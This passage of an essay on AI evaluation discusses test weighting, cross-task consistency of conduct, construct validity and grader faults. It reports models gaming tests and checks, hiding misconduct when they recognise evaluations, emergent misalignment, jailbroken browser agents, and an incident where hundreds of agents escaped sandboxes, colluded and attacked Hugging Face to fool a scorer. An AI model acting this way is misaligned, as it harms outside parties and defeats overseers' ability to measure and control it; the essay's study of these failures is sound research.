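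Errors that users are less likely to catch should also get more weight. Suppose the assistant makes 60 errors in 1,000 letters and 60 in 1,000 summaries. The doctor reads each letter and catches 50 of the errors. She catches only 5 of the errors in the summaries, because checking a summary means rereading the notes, which the summary was supposed to save her from doing. Ten errors in letters and 55 in summaries get through, so if the errors are equally harmful, summaries should have 5.5 times the weight. These weights will be wrong if the doctor stops reading the letters. They also depend on who the user is, since a pharmacist will notice a wrong dose that a patient won't. An evaluator who relies on a user's checks should state them as a condition of the verdict.

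Temptation is mostly a reason to include a task. A tempting task is one where the system could gain from misconduct, such as when an assistant can get credit for a finished job by claiming to have phoned a patient it never reached. Without such tasks, a test could fail to distinguish an honest assistant from one that has had no occasion to lie. But strong temptations may be rare in real work, in which case giving these tasks a high weight would make the average a poor estimate of ordinary conduct. It's also hard to know what tempts a model. An evaluator can offer it a bribe, but whether that tempts it presumably depends on what its training rewarded, which may have been pleasing the user or finishing quickly. It is best to report these results separately and to weight them only in proportion to the harm that such misconduct would do in use.

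Some tasks, such as honest reporting, matter because other checks depend on them. If evaluators grade the assistant from its own log and it leaves out half its failures, a measured score of 0.94 corresponds to a true score of 0.88 on every task they grade this way. Nag and colleagues similarly give their highest weights to preserving the instruction and getting correct tool output, because a failure at either invalidates every later stage. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) proposes calculating importance from such connections. To make assessment less subjective, it applies PageRank, which ranks a web page by the links it receives, to the European expert group's requirements for trustworthy AI. This would make the calculation repeatable, but someone still has to decide which requirements are linked.

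When other scores depend on one stage, giving that stage extra weight is the wrong response. If a corrupted instruction spoils the later stages, their scores will already be low, and a high weight on the instruction counts the same failure several times. If the log is unreliable, the other scores are unknown rather than lower, and no weight can correct for that. It is better to make honest reporting a condition that the system must meet before anyone considers its other scores. An agent can also lose marks for a tool's error. AgentAudit's measure of tool correctness checks whether a tool returned the right answer, so if an attacker tampers with a flight-price tool, an agent that faithfully repeats the false price scores lower. That is reasonable in a test of the whole installation, but not in a ranking of models.

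People who are affected by a system but don't use it are easy to leave out, because they make no requests and buy no licences. A sample of the clinic's work reflects what the staff ask for. A patient whose record the assistant discloses never appears in that sample as a user, and the clinic bears only part of the harm. This is a strong reason to include tasks such as confidentiality, and AILuminate does include privacy, defamation and hate among its hazards. It is harder to decide who speaks for these people and what to do when their interests conflict with each other's or with the user's. A landlord's negotiating agent that gave equal weight to the tenant's interests would no longer be the landlord's agent. But an evaluator can protect the tenant from being deceived without requiring the agent to concede a lower rent. One way to do this is to limit the permitted weightings. For example,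 a regulator might let buyers set their own weights as long as confidentiality always gets at least a tenth of the total.

### Counting the same thing twice

The plain mean gives a topic more weight the more tests it has. Suppose the clinic splits authorised actions into two tests, one on asking before sending a letter and one on asking before deleting a file, and each assistant gets its old score on both. With seven tests, A's mean falls to 0.93 and B's stays at 0.94, so B takes the lead even though neither assistant's behaviour has changed. A vendor could shift the ranking the other way by adding tests of scheduling.

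Adding an exact copy of a test does not change the minimum score or a dominance comparison. With real data, the minimum has a milder problem, because the lowest of ten noisy scores tends to be lower than the lowest of six. For a mean, the usual way to avoid overcounting similar tests is to group them, average within each group, and assign weights to the groups. AgentAudit could do something similar with its modules, because a successful jailbreak, in which a user persuades a model to ignore its safety training, can lower the scores for instruction integrity, alignment and security, which together carry a third of the weight.

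An evaluator might form the groups by looking for tests whose scores rise and fall together across many systems. This works for judging how much new evidence each test provides, but it can go wrong if she wants to add up harm. Systems that protect patients' addresses may nearly always protect their diagnoses too, so testing for the second would add little evidence. But an assistant that leaks both does two kinds of damage, perhaps to different people. She could reasonably drop one of the tests to save money, as long as she gives the remaining one the combined weight of both.

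## Whether good conduct carries over from one task to another

An evaluator might drop a test of whether a system protects patients' diagnoses, because systems that protect patients' addresses nearly always protect their diagnoses too. That decision assumes that good conduct carries over from one task to the other. Anyone who calls a system trustworthy after a limited number of tests makes a similar assumption. Psychologists measured how far conduct carries over in people long before there were AI systems to test.

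### Honesty in schoolchildren

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave American schoolchildren, about 11,000 by the usual count, chances to cheat, lie and steal, apparently without risk of being caught. In one test, the children marked their own work from an answer key, not knowing that the researchers had copied their original answers. In another, they had to write inside small circles with their eyes shut, so an excellent score showed that a child had peeked. Other tests involved homework, self-reported athletic records, and coins the children could pocket.

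Hartshorne and May published the results in *Studies in Deceit* (1928). The correlation between one test of honesty and another averaged about 0.2, though later writers usually quote 0.23. With a correlation of 0.23, results on one test account for only about 5% of the variation on the other (0.23² ≈ 0.05). A child who copied answers in class might well leave the coins alone. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is not an "inner entity" but "a function of the situation".

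In *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Lack of Character*, the philosopher John Doris distinguishes two ways conduct can be regular. Stability means acting the same way when a similar situation recurs, and consistency means acting the same way across different situations that call for the same trait, including some that make good conduct hard. Doris accepts that people are often stable but denies that they are usually consistent. The distinction matters for AI because a benchmark with a thousand questions of one kind measures something close to stability, while a general claim of trustworthiness requires evidence of consistency.

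### The dispute over character

Gilbert Harman and John Doris used the psychologists' findings against Aristotelian virtue ethics, in which a good person acts well in all sorts of circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), they relied mostly on studies of helping, which psychologists have examined far more than honesty. Doris's *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (1998) opens with a study by Isen and Levin in which a woman working for the researchers dropped a folder of papers in front of people leaving a phone booth. Fourteen of the 16 people who had found a dime in the coin slot helped her, compared with one of the 25 who had found nothing.

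Doris expects a compassionate person to help with a probability markedly above chance in situations that call for compassion, though not necessarily every time. She shouldn't need to find a dime first. He argues that most people fail even this standard and instead have "local" traits, such as being helpful after finding a dime. One person may have many local traits, some good and some bad, so a man who is honest with his employer may lie to his wife.

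Critics have questioned both the evidence and the conclusions drawn from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the dime study has had replication problems, though other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern. It also describes an analysis of 219 security-camera recordings of aggression in public places. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the incidents, but on average about 16 were present and fewer than four stepped in, so any particular bystander was unlikely to help.

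Many defenders of Aristotle reply that virtue is rare, as Aristotle thought. Even if the average correlation across thousands of children is low, a few of them may have been honest on every test. This reply matters to an evaluator because she wants to know about one system, and the average system may be a poor guide to it.

Rachana Kamtekar argues that conduct can look inconsistent to an observer and still be consistent with the person's own goals and values. Perhaps a boy who would never steal sees no harm in peeping during a silly game with circles. The experimenters class both as matters of "honesty", but he doesn't. Evaluators face the same difficulty when they group tasks. They may class leaking a record and inventing a phone call as failures of "integrity", even though nothing in a model's training connected the two.

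Doris also argues that conduct is better evidence of a trait in what he calls diagnostic situations, which are unfavourable enough that people behave differently from one another. If someone is friendly at a party where almost everyone is friendly, the party may explain the friendliness. Passing a safety test that every current model passes may be weak evidence for the same reason.

### Why a stable average may not predict the next task

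The psychologist Seymour Epstein defended the idea of personality traits by looking at averages instead of single acts. A single act depends on many passing influences, such as a headache or a distracting neighbour, which tend to cancel out over many occasions. According to *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, Epstein showed in 1979 that reliability rises for several kinds of response as researchers average over more occasions.

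His reply is correct, but it supports only some general claims. Suppose that the correlation between any two honesty tasks is r, and that an evaluator averages n of them. The reliability of the average is the correlation we should expect between it and the average of n other tasks of the same sort:

reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The correlation between the average and a single new task is:

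√(r × reliability)

With r = 0.23, these give:

| Number of tasks averaged | Reliability of the average | Correlation with one new task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.48 |

Nine tasks give a respectable reliability of 0.73, but the average still accounts for only 17% of the variation on the next task. Adding more tasks cannot raise the correlation between the average and the next task, shown in the last column, above √0.23, or about 0.48. Suppose a girl's nine-task average is one standard deviation above the mean, higher than roughly 84% of children. If scores follow a bell curve, she still has about a one in three chance of being less honest than the average child on the next task.

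Whether it matters that good conduct carries over between tasks depends on which general claim the evaluations are meant to support. A system's average conduct on past tasks predicts its average conduct on future tasks well if the tasks are of the same sort, and the statistical view requires no more than this. The average gives much weaker support to Simion and Kelp's claim, which is about every relevant task.

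Noise was part of the problem in the children's case, because each child usually had only one chance to cheat in each way. If a single test had a reliability of 0.6, the correlation between children's underlying tendencies on two tasks would be 0.23 / 0.6, or about 0.38, and the ceiling for predicting a child's tendency on a new task would rise to about 0.62. Evaluators of AI can repeat each task hundreds of times and remove most of this noise. The remaining shortfall from perfect prediction comes from real differences between tasks, which repetition can't remove.

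### Correlations between models' scores

Language models' scores on tests of ability correlate far more strongly with one another than the children's honesty scores did. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between ability tests. At that level, a model's average score on twelve tests would correlate about 0.84 with its score on a new one.

Researchers use factor analysis to look for a smaller set of underlying quantities, called factors, that would explain such correlations. Ilić and Gignac's data fit one strong general factor. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, and named them reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The analysis of 44 benchmarks found eight. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the number of factors depends on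 which tests and models the researchers include and how much variation they are willing to leave unexplained, and because a general factor can exist alongside narrower ones.

A high correlation also depends on how much the models differ in ability. Among hundreds of models, some are weak and others strong at nearly everything, which raises correlations. A buyer usually chooses among a few strong models. If the scores on her shortlist have only a quarter of the original spread on the first test, and the slope and scatter of the relationship stay the same, the correlation falls from 0.73 to about 0.26, close to the schoolchildren's.

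These results are mostly about ability, and a general factor in ability doesn't imply one in honesty or restraint. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined each model's results on standard capability benchmarks into one score, then checked how safety benchmarks correlated with it. Scores on several of these rose strongly with capability, including those on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Others had little relation to it, and on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked less safe. Ren and colleagues warned that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing.

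Their finding means that two safety tests can correlate because both correlate with capability, even if good conduct doesn't carry over from one task to another. If each test correlates 0.8 with capability and they have nothing else in common, they will correlate 0.64 with each other (0.8 × 0.8). If an evaluator observes a correlation of 0.70, the correlation among models of equal capability would be only (0.70 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or about 0.17, so the 0.70 is weaker evidence of general good conduct than it appears.

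Later tests have tried to measure conduct separately from ability. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) first records what a model answers when it has no reason to lie, then pressures it to say something else. A model that gives a wrong answer both times is mistaken but not dishonest. Larger models were more accurate on this benchmark but not more honest, so a buyer couldn't infer a model's honesty from its accuracy.

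### Agreement across models and consistency within one

All these correlations measure whether the models that do best on one task also tend to do best on another. Even when they do, a given model may behave much better on one task than on the other.

| Model | First pair: task 1 | First pair: task 2 | Second pair: task 1 | Second pair: task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
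| Q | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| R | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

In the first pair, the correlation is 1, even though every model does much worse on the second task. The correlation is −1 in the second pair, where every model does well on both tasks. Someone choosing between P and R could use the first correlation, but deciding whether P is good enough for an untested task requires knowing how much P's own scores vary from task to task.

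Scores on some tasks can be a very poor guide to conduct on another, as the clinic's System A shows. A manager who had seen only its first five scores would probably have expected a similar score on the sixth task, but it scored 0.80. The first five tasks mostly tested competence or discretion, and staying within authorised actions may depend on something else.

Several studies have tested whether the same models behave differently when the task or wording changes. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) measured models' trust in human experts and algorithms in two ways. They first asked eight models to rate each from 1 to 100 on 27 tasks, such as piloting a plane and recommending music. Every model rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

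For the second, they chose six of those tasks and showed each model ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the correct answers. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the model had to bet $100 on one of them. Each was the stronger in half the trials, so an unbiased model would have bet on them equally often. The models favoured the algorithm, choosing it in about 70% of trials when the task was to predict students' performance. The preference disappeared when both predictors had neutral labels and neither was a human, so the word "human" seems to have caused it.

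Only the second test supplied a record of performance, so a person could sensibly trust doctors more in general and still bet on an algorithm with better results. But that doesn't justify betting on the algorithm when its results were worse, as some models did. These findings date from mid-2024. Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. The average gap in ratings was close to zero and the bets were much more accurate, though a small discrepancy remained in the opposite direction. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a pattern of carry-over in one generation of models will hold in the next.

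Harmlessness can also fail to carry over from conversation to action. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents* (Kumar et al., 2024) found that models which refused harmful requests as chatbots often attempted them when controlling a web browser. After people reworded the requests, an agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 out of 100. Developers have since trained models specifically for agentic work, so that figure is out of date. But the problem may recur whenever a model gets a new kind of tool, because its safety training may have covered only the old ones.

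Asking a model about itself cannot replace testing its behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behaviour on tasks involving risk-taking, honesty, social bias and flattery. The answers predicted the behaviour poorly. Giving a model a persona reliably changed how it described itself but had little or no consistent effect on what it did. Doris makes a similar complaint about personality psychology, where questionnaires are easy to administer but often have almost no correlation with conduct.

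### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

The evidence so far suggests that good conduct is a collection of habits specific to particular tasks, but one line of experiments suggests that conduct can carry over. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a programming request with insecure code and didn't mention the flaw. They then asked it open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as recommending something dangerous or saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave almost none. On a wider set of questions, the trained model's rate was about 6%.

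In the control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The code alone therefore can't explain the change, and something about writing insecure code for an unsuspecting user seems to have mattered.

The most natural explanation is that the two kinds of conduct share a cause inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that they associated with morally dubious characters in the model's training text. Strengthening the pattern made misaligned answers more common, and weakening it made them less common. Retraining on a few hundred examples of good conduct largely reversed the misalignment, which suggests that good conduct may also carry over to other tasks.

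Similarity between the test questions and the training data may explain part of the effect. Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when they asked for replies formatted like code. But resemblance to code can't fully explain it, because *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced the same effect by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Some of these models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

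Soligo, Turner and colleagues offer another explanation, that training produces general misconduct more easily than misconduct in one field. They could train a model to give bad medical advice and behave normally elsewhere only by penalising changes in its other answers. If they are right, the training may have created the shared cause, which need not have played any part in the original model's good conduct.

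One bad influence can spoil a model's conduct on many tasks even if its good conduct on each task depends on separate training. The experiments therefore give more support for distrusting a model on other tasks after a revealing failure than for trusting it on other tasks after a series of passes.

The misconduct spread unevenly. Betley's insecure-code models still refused most plainly harmful requests, unlike models trained to comply with them. Misaligned answers were also a minority, so a short test could easily miss them. If 6% of answers were misaligned, ten independent questions would produce no misaligned answer about 54% of the time (0.94¹⁰).

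In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming exercises, then trained it on exercises where cheating worked. After learning to cheat, the model also misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging code meant to detect cheating. The researchers then gave it ordinary safety training on chat conversations. It behaved well in later chats but continued to misbehave on some agentic tasks. An evaluator who tested it only in conversation would have seen consistently good behavior and wrongly concluded that it behaved well on other tasks too.

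The same researchers found that when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the misconduct spread much less. This fits Betley's security-class control. In both cases, what carried over seems to have depended on what the conduct meant in its setting, and a list of tasks and scores doesn't record that meaning.

### Inference from shared features

If conduct carries over between some tasks but not others, an evaluator needs to say which. One simple method is to break each task into features and assume that trust carries over where the features match. Lin and Dong (2017), in *Clarifying Trust in Social Internet of Things*, proposed this for networks of devices that request services from one another. In their example, Alice wants live traffic information from Bob's smartphone, which has given her location data and images before, but never traffic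 reports. A traffic report depends largely on location and images, but models that treat every task as separate can't use her past experience with the phone to judge whether to trust it for this one.

Their method has two steps. For each feature of the new task, Alice takes the average of her trust in the phone on past tasks with that feature, giving more weight to tasks where the feature mattered more. She then adds up these estimates, weighted by how much each feature matters in the new task:

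trust in new task = Σᵢ wᵢ × (Σₖ vᵢₖ × tₖ / Σₖ vᵢₖ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of feature i in the new task, vᵢₖ is its weight in past task k, and tₖ is her trust in the phone on task k.

Suppose Alice's trust in the phone is 0.9 for a task that involved only location, and 0.6 for tagging street photographs, where location and image quality mattered equally. Her estimate for location is (1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5, or 0.8. Her estimate for image quality is 0.6, because only the tagging task involved it. If a traffic report depends 40% on location and 60% on image quality, her trust in the phone for that task is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.68.

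Lin and Dong allow an inference only if every feature of the new task appears in some past task. Suppose the clinic wants its assistant to reply to complaints, which involves writing, confidentiality and deciding whether to admit fault. The clinic has tested the first two but not the third, so their method gives no figure, whereas a plain average of the six scores would.

The formula itself has two weaknesses. If the photographs were bad only because of the phone's camera, the formula still attributes part of the failure to the location sensor, which is why Alice's estimate for location fell from 0.9 to 0.8. The sum is also a weighted mean, so a high score on one feature can make up for a low score on another. A phone with perfect location data and a broken camera would get 0.4 for traffic reports, even if it couldn't produce one.

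A more basic problem is that an evaluator has to choose the features and may miss one that matters. In the browser experiments, the feature that mattered was whether the model answered in words or acted. An evaluator might have noted only that the request was harmful, which was equally true in a chat window and with an agent. In Doris's phone booth example, the feature was a dime, which few people would have listed as relevant to compassion. Lin and Dong tested their model on simulated and experimental networks of devices, whose features are easier to list than those of a conversation.

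An evaluator can check her list of features by leaving out one task she has already tested, predicting its score from the others, and comparing the prediction with the result. If the clinic did this with System A and left out authorised actions, it would predict a score near 0.98, but the result would be 0.80. The clinic would then learn, before relying on the list for complaints, that the list lacked a feature or that no other task it had tested had that feature. The evaluator can also change one feature at a time, for example by giving the assistant the same request first as a question and then as an action to carry out.

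### How users generalise

Users also judge, usually informally, whether an agent's good conduct on one task will carry over to another. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science students used an AI agent for five everyday tasks and rated it after each. Their trust varied by task. They were comfortable letting it search files and plan a schedule, but wanted to give approval before it emailed a professor. The email task had the sharpest drop in trust, to 3.10 out of 5, and the strongest wish for approval, at 4.65. Checking an assignment before submission had higher stakes but didn't produce the same reaction, apparently because the students could verify the result and nothing left the computer without their involvement.

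This is sensible, but it mostly reflects how serious a mistake would be and doesn't show that the students could predict where the agent would fail. The study also cites Biswas and colleagues, who found that people's expectations of a multi-purpose AI system depend on the order of their experiences, and that people adjust them only cautiously from task to task. A user who starts with something the system does well may keep too high an opinion of it.

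In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) showed people whether a respondent had answered one question correctly and asked whether the respondent would get another right. They collected about 19,000 such predictions across 79 kinds of task. People's expectations followed regular patterns but often didn't match the models' strengths. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because its successes made them overconfident.

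This is probably because people reason about models as they would about one another. A person who can solve a hard physics problem can almost certainly do simple arithmetic, but a model may lack the easier skill, or have it only when the question takes a familiar form.

Professionals make this mistake too. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business tasks to 758 consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. GPT-4 improved their work on a set of tasks within its abilities. The researchers chose another task because it looked no harder but GPT-4 would get it wrong. On that task, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. Newer models could probably do that task, but users still have to guess at their limits. At the clinic, a receptionist who has seen the assistant write a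 hundred good appointment letters may assume that it can also answer a complaint, because the reply is a letter too.

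## Whether tests show how a system behaves in use

A clinic could avoid the receptionist's mistake by also testing the assistant on complaints, but the assistant might still handle real complaints differently from test ones. Psychologists face a similar problem because they can't check a test score against a trait such as honesty, which they can't observe directly. They use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what its makers claim it measures. An "honesty" test that mostly measures a model's factual recall has low construct validity, however carefully the evaluator runs it.

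### Why more tests may not help

Suppose the assistant does 80% of its real work properly, and that every test score contains two errors. One is particular to the test and comes from, for example, a lucky choice of questions. These errors are independent and typically about 0.05 in size. The other error is common to all the tests. Every grader takes the assistant's word that it has finished a job, which adds 0.08 to each score. The average score is then:

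0.80 + 0.08 + the average of the tests' own errors

| Number of tests | Typical size of the average own error | Shared error | Typical 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.08 | 0.78 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.08 | 0.85 to 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.87 to 0.89 |

The range from one test is wide but includes the true rate of 0.80, while the range from a hundred tests is narrow and excludes it. The tests agree closely with one another, so the evaluator can't tell from the scores that they share an error. Requiring a minimum score on every task wouldn't help, since the error raises every score. She can find the error only by using a method that doesn't share it, such as checking by hand whether the assistant finished the jobs.

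### What benchmark makers do about validity

In *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Most of the papers (78%) defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" often are. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took all their items from easily obtained data. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results, and only 53% offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

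These percentages are approximate because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately. The papers also date from 2024 or earlier, and a paper can omit the evidence for a valid benchmark. Still, some of the faults clearly matter. For example, if a benchmark reuses problems from a mathematics exam taken without calculators, most of its numbers will be easy to work with, and a good score wouldn't predict how a model does with larger ones.

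The review proposes a checklist for matching claims to evidence, under which benchmark makers define the property and say what they have left out, measure its parts separately, control for unrelated abilities, and choose items that represent the whole range of the task. To claim that its assistant "handles complaints well", the clinic could draw the test complaints at random from last year's file and score the admission of fault separately from the writing. It could also check whether the assistant can fill in the complaints form, so that a formatting mistake wouldn't count as bad judgement.

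The checklist works well for a narrow claim. For the claim "the system is trustworthy", it requires a definition but provides no basis for choosing among the five views of what the claim means.

Evaluators can also compare tests with one another. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same property, and discriminant validity if its results don't simply track those of tests of different properties. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both ideas to examine 56 AI benchmarks. But agreement is weak evidence of validity when the tests share a flaw, because the flaw can make them agree.

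### Faulty graders and unstable passes

Graders can be too strict as well as too generous. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 problems from SWE-bench, a test of coding agents. They flagged 61% of the problems because the automatic tests might reject valid solutions.

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, looked for errors in the other direction by auditing passes that agents had already received. They ran five models on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks that programs grade. They trusted a pass only if it met four conditions:

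- Running the grader again on the saved output confirmed the pass.
- The answer came from work that they could trace in the record of the run.
- The agent made no serious false claim about what it had done.
- Five runs of the task all gave the same grade: pass, partial or fail.

Only 19 of 84 passes (23%) met all four. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 did (42%).

A pass that fails this audit can still be correct. Some failed because nobody could rerun the grader offline, though excluding those raises the first figure only to 26%. But for each model, between 2 and 9 recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam became failures when the researchers reran the grader.

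Averaging would fix some of these problems but not others. Instability was the most common problem on Terminal-Bench, affecting 68 of the 180 passes. More runs help because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. On Agents' Last Exam, unstable passes tended to be lucky and unstable failures unlucky, and the overall average hardly changed when the researchers repeated the tasks.

Untraceable answers, by contrast, can only raise a score. They accounted for 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 passes in this part of the audit, but only 1 of Claude Opus 5's 22. A buyer who saw only the pass counts would have missed this difference in how the models got their results.

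The audit also has weaknesses. When the researchers planted fabricated answers, their check caught 36 of 38 of one kind but only 2 of 45 of another. Their measure of stability gave inconsistent results, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 changing grade on 25% of tasks in one set of runs and 46% in another. Sediqin and colleagues work for a company, Centific, and nobody appears to have repeated the audit independently.

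### Cheating and the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, faced a harder grading problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI in June. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

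| How cheating counts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding those attempts seems fairer, but it left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

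More tasks of the same kind wouldn't have shown how capable the model was if it had cheated on them too. METR used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI progress to judge that the model's abilities in software and research weren't significantly beyond the state of the art. This reasoning is closer to a safety case than to relying on a test score.

The cheating may be more informative than the time horizon about whether the model is trustworthy. But the cheating rate is also hard to interpret, because METR could count only the cheating it detected and believes that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

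METR was somewhat reassured that the misconduct was so overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would worry more if a later model showed far less misconduct, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A lower measured rate could therefore mean that a model misbehaves less or that it hides its misconduct better, and an evaluator can't tell which from the rate alone.

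### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could cause the same error in every test the model recognises. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues). The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or doing badly on purpose. Across 26 evaluations, the model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

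But the models' written reasoning often showed that they suspected a test. The researchers found evidence that this suspicion reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them, so they couldn't rule out that the suspicion explained part of the improvement.

Models can recognise many tests when asked to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models records of tests and of real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This result doesn't show how often models consider whether they are being tested when no one asks.

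According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned in 16% of samples that it might be in an alignment evaluation, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised them and written about it less often. METR also saw the model reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation.

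OpenAI reports that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was flagged for more serious kinds of misconduct about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. But it acknowledges that the model's ability to recognize tests limits what its alignment results show about how the model behaves outside them.

Suppose that, before testing, an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model behaves well everywhere, a 40% chance that it misbehaves openly, and a 10% chance that it misbehaves only when it does not detect a test. A long series of passes practically rules out the second possibility, which raises the probability that the model behaves well everywhere to about 83% (0.50 / 0.60). Ten thousand more tests that the model recognises would not raise it further, because a model of the third kind would pass them too.

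### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test and obtained credentials, some internal data and private code. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet and intended them to work separately, but the agents got past these controls.

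Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, so some details may be wrong.

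The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to get a better result on the evaluation. They had already worked out how to produce correct answers by cheating, but they believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had found the answers. According to METR, they attacked mostly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The scorer did not check how answers were found, so the attack gained them nothing.

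Faulty tasks also contributed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution. Those 198 made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The model mainly responsible had also cheated more often as its training went on, and training had sometimes rewarded the cheating.

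Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One hesitated, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Others found the message board, concluded that the activity was unethical and left. A test of one agent working alone might have revealed little about how it would respond to hundreds of others urging it on.

It is hard to say how much of this had been covered by earlier evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, two days before the break-in, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had been unable to carry out autonomous attacks on well-defended targets from start to finish. It also reported that the model went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

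The incident doesn't refute those results. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The agents also shared their discoveries, which let them do things that one agent might not have managed alone.

ExploitGym measured whether a model could exploit a flaw, so a good score didn't show that the model would stay within the limits of its task. After the incident, OpenAI created an evaluation of how readily models attack outside systems during ExploitGym. In early experiments with it, this tendency was more than 100 times lower when the model had the instructions and software that customers use. The July test therefore probably overstated the danger to customers. But OpenAI itself was using the model under the conditions of that test, and Hugging Face was harmed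 as a result.

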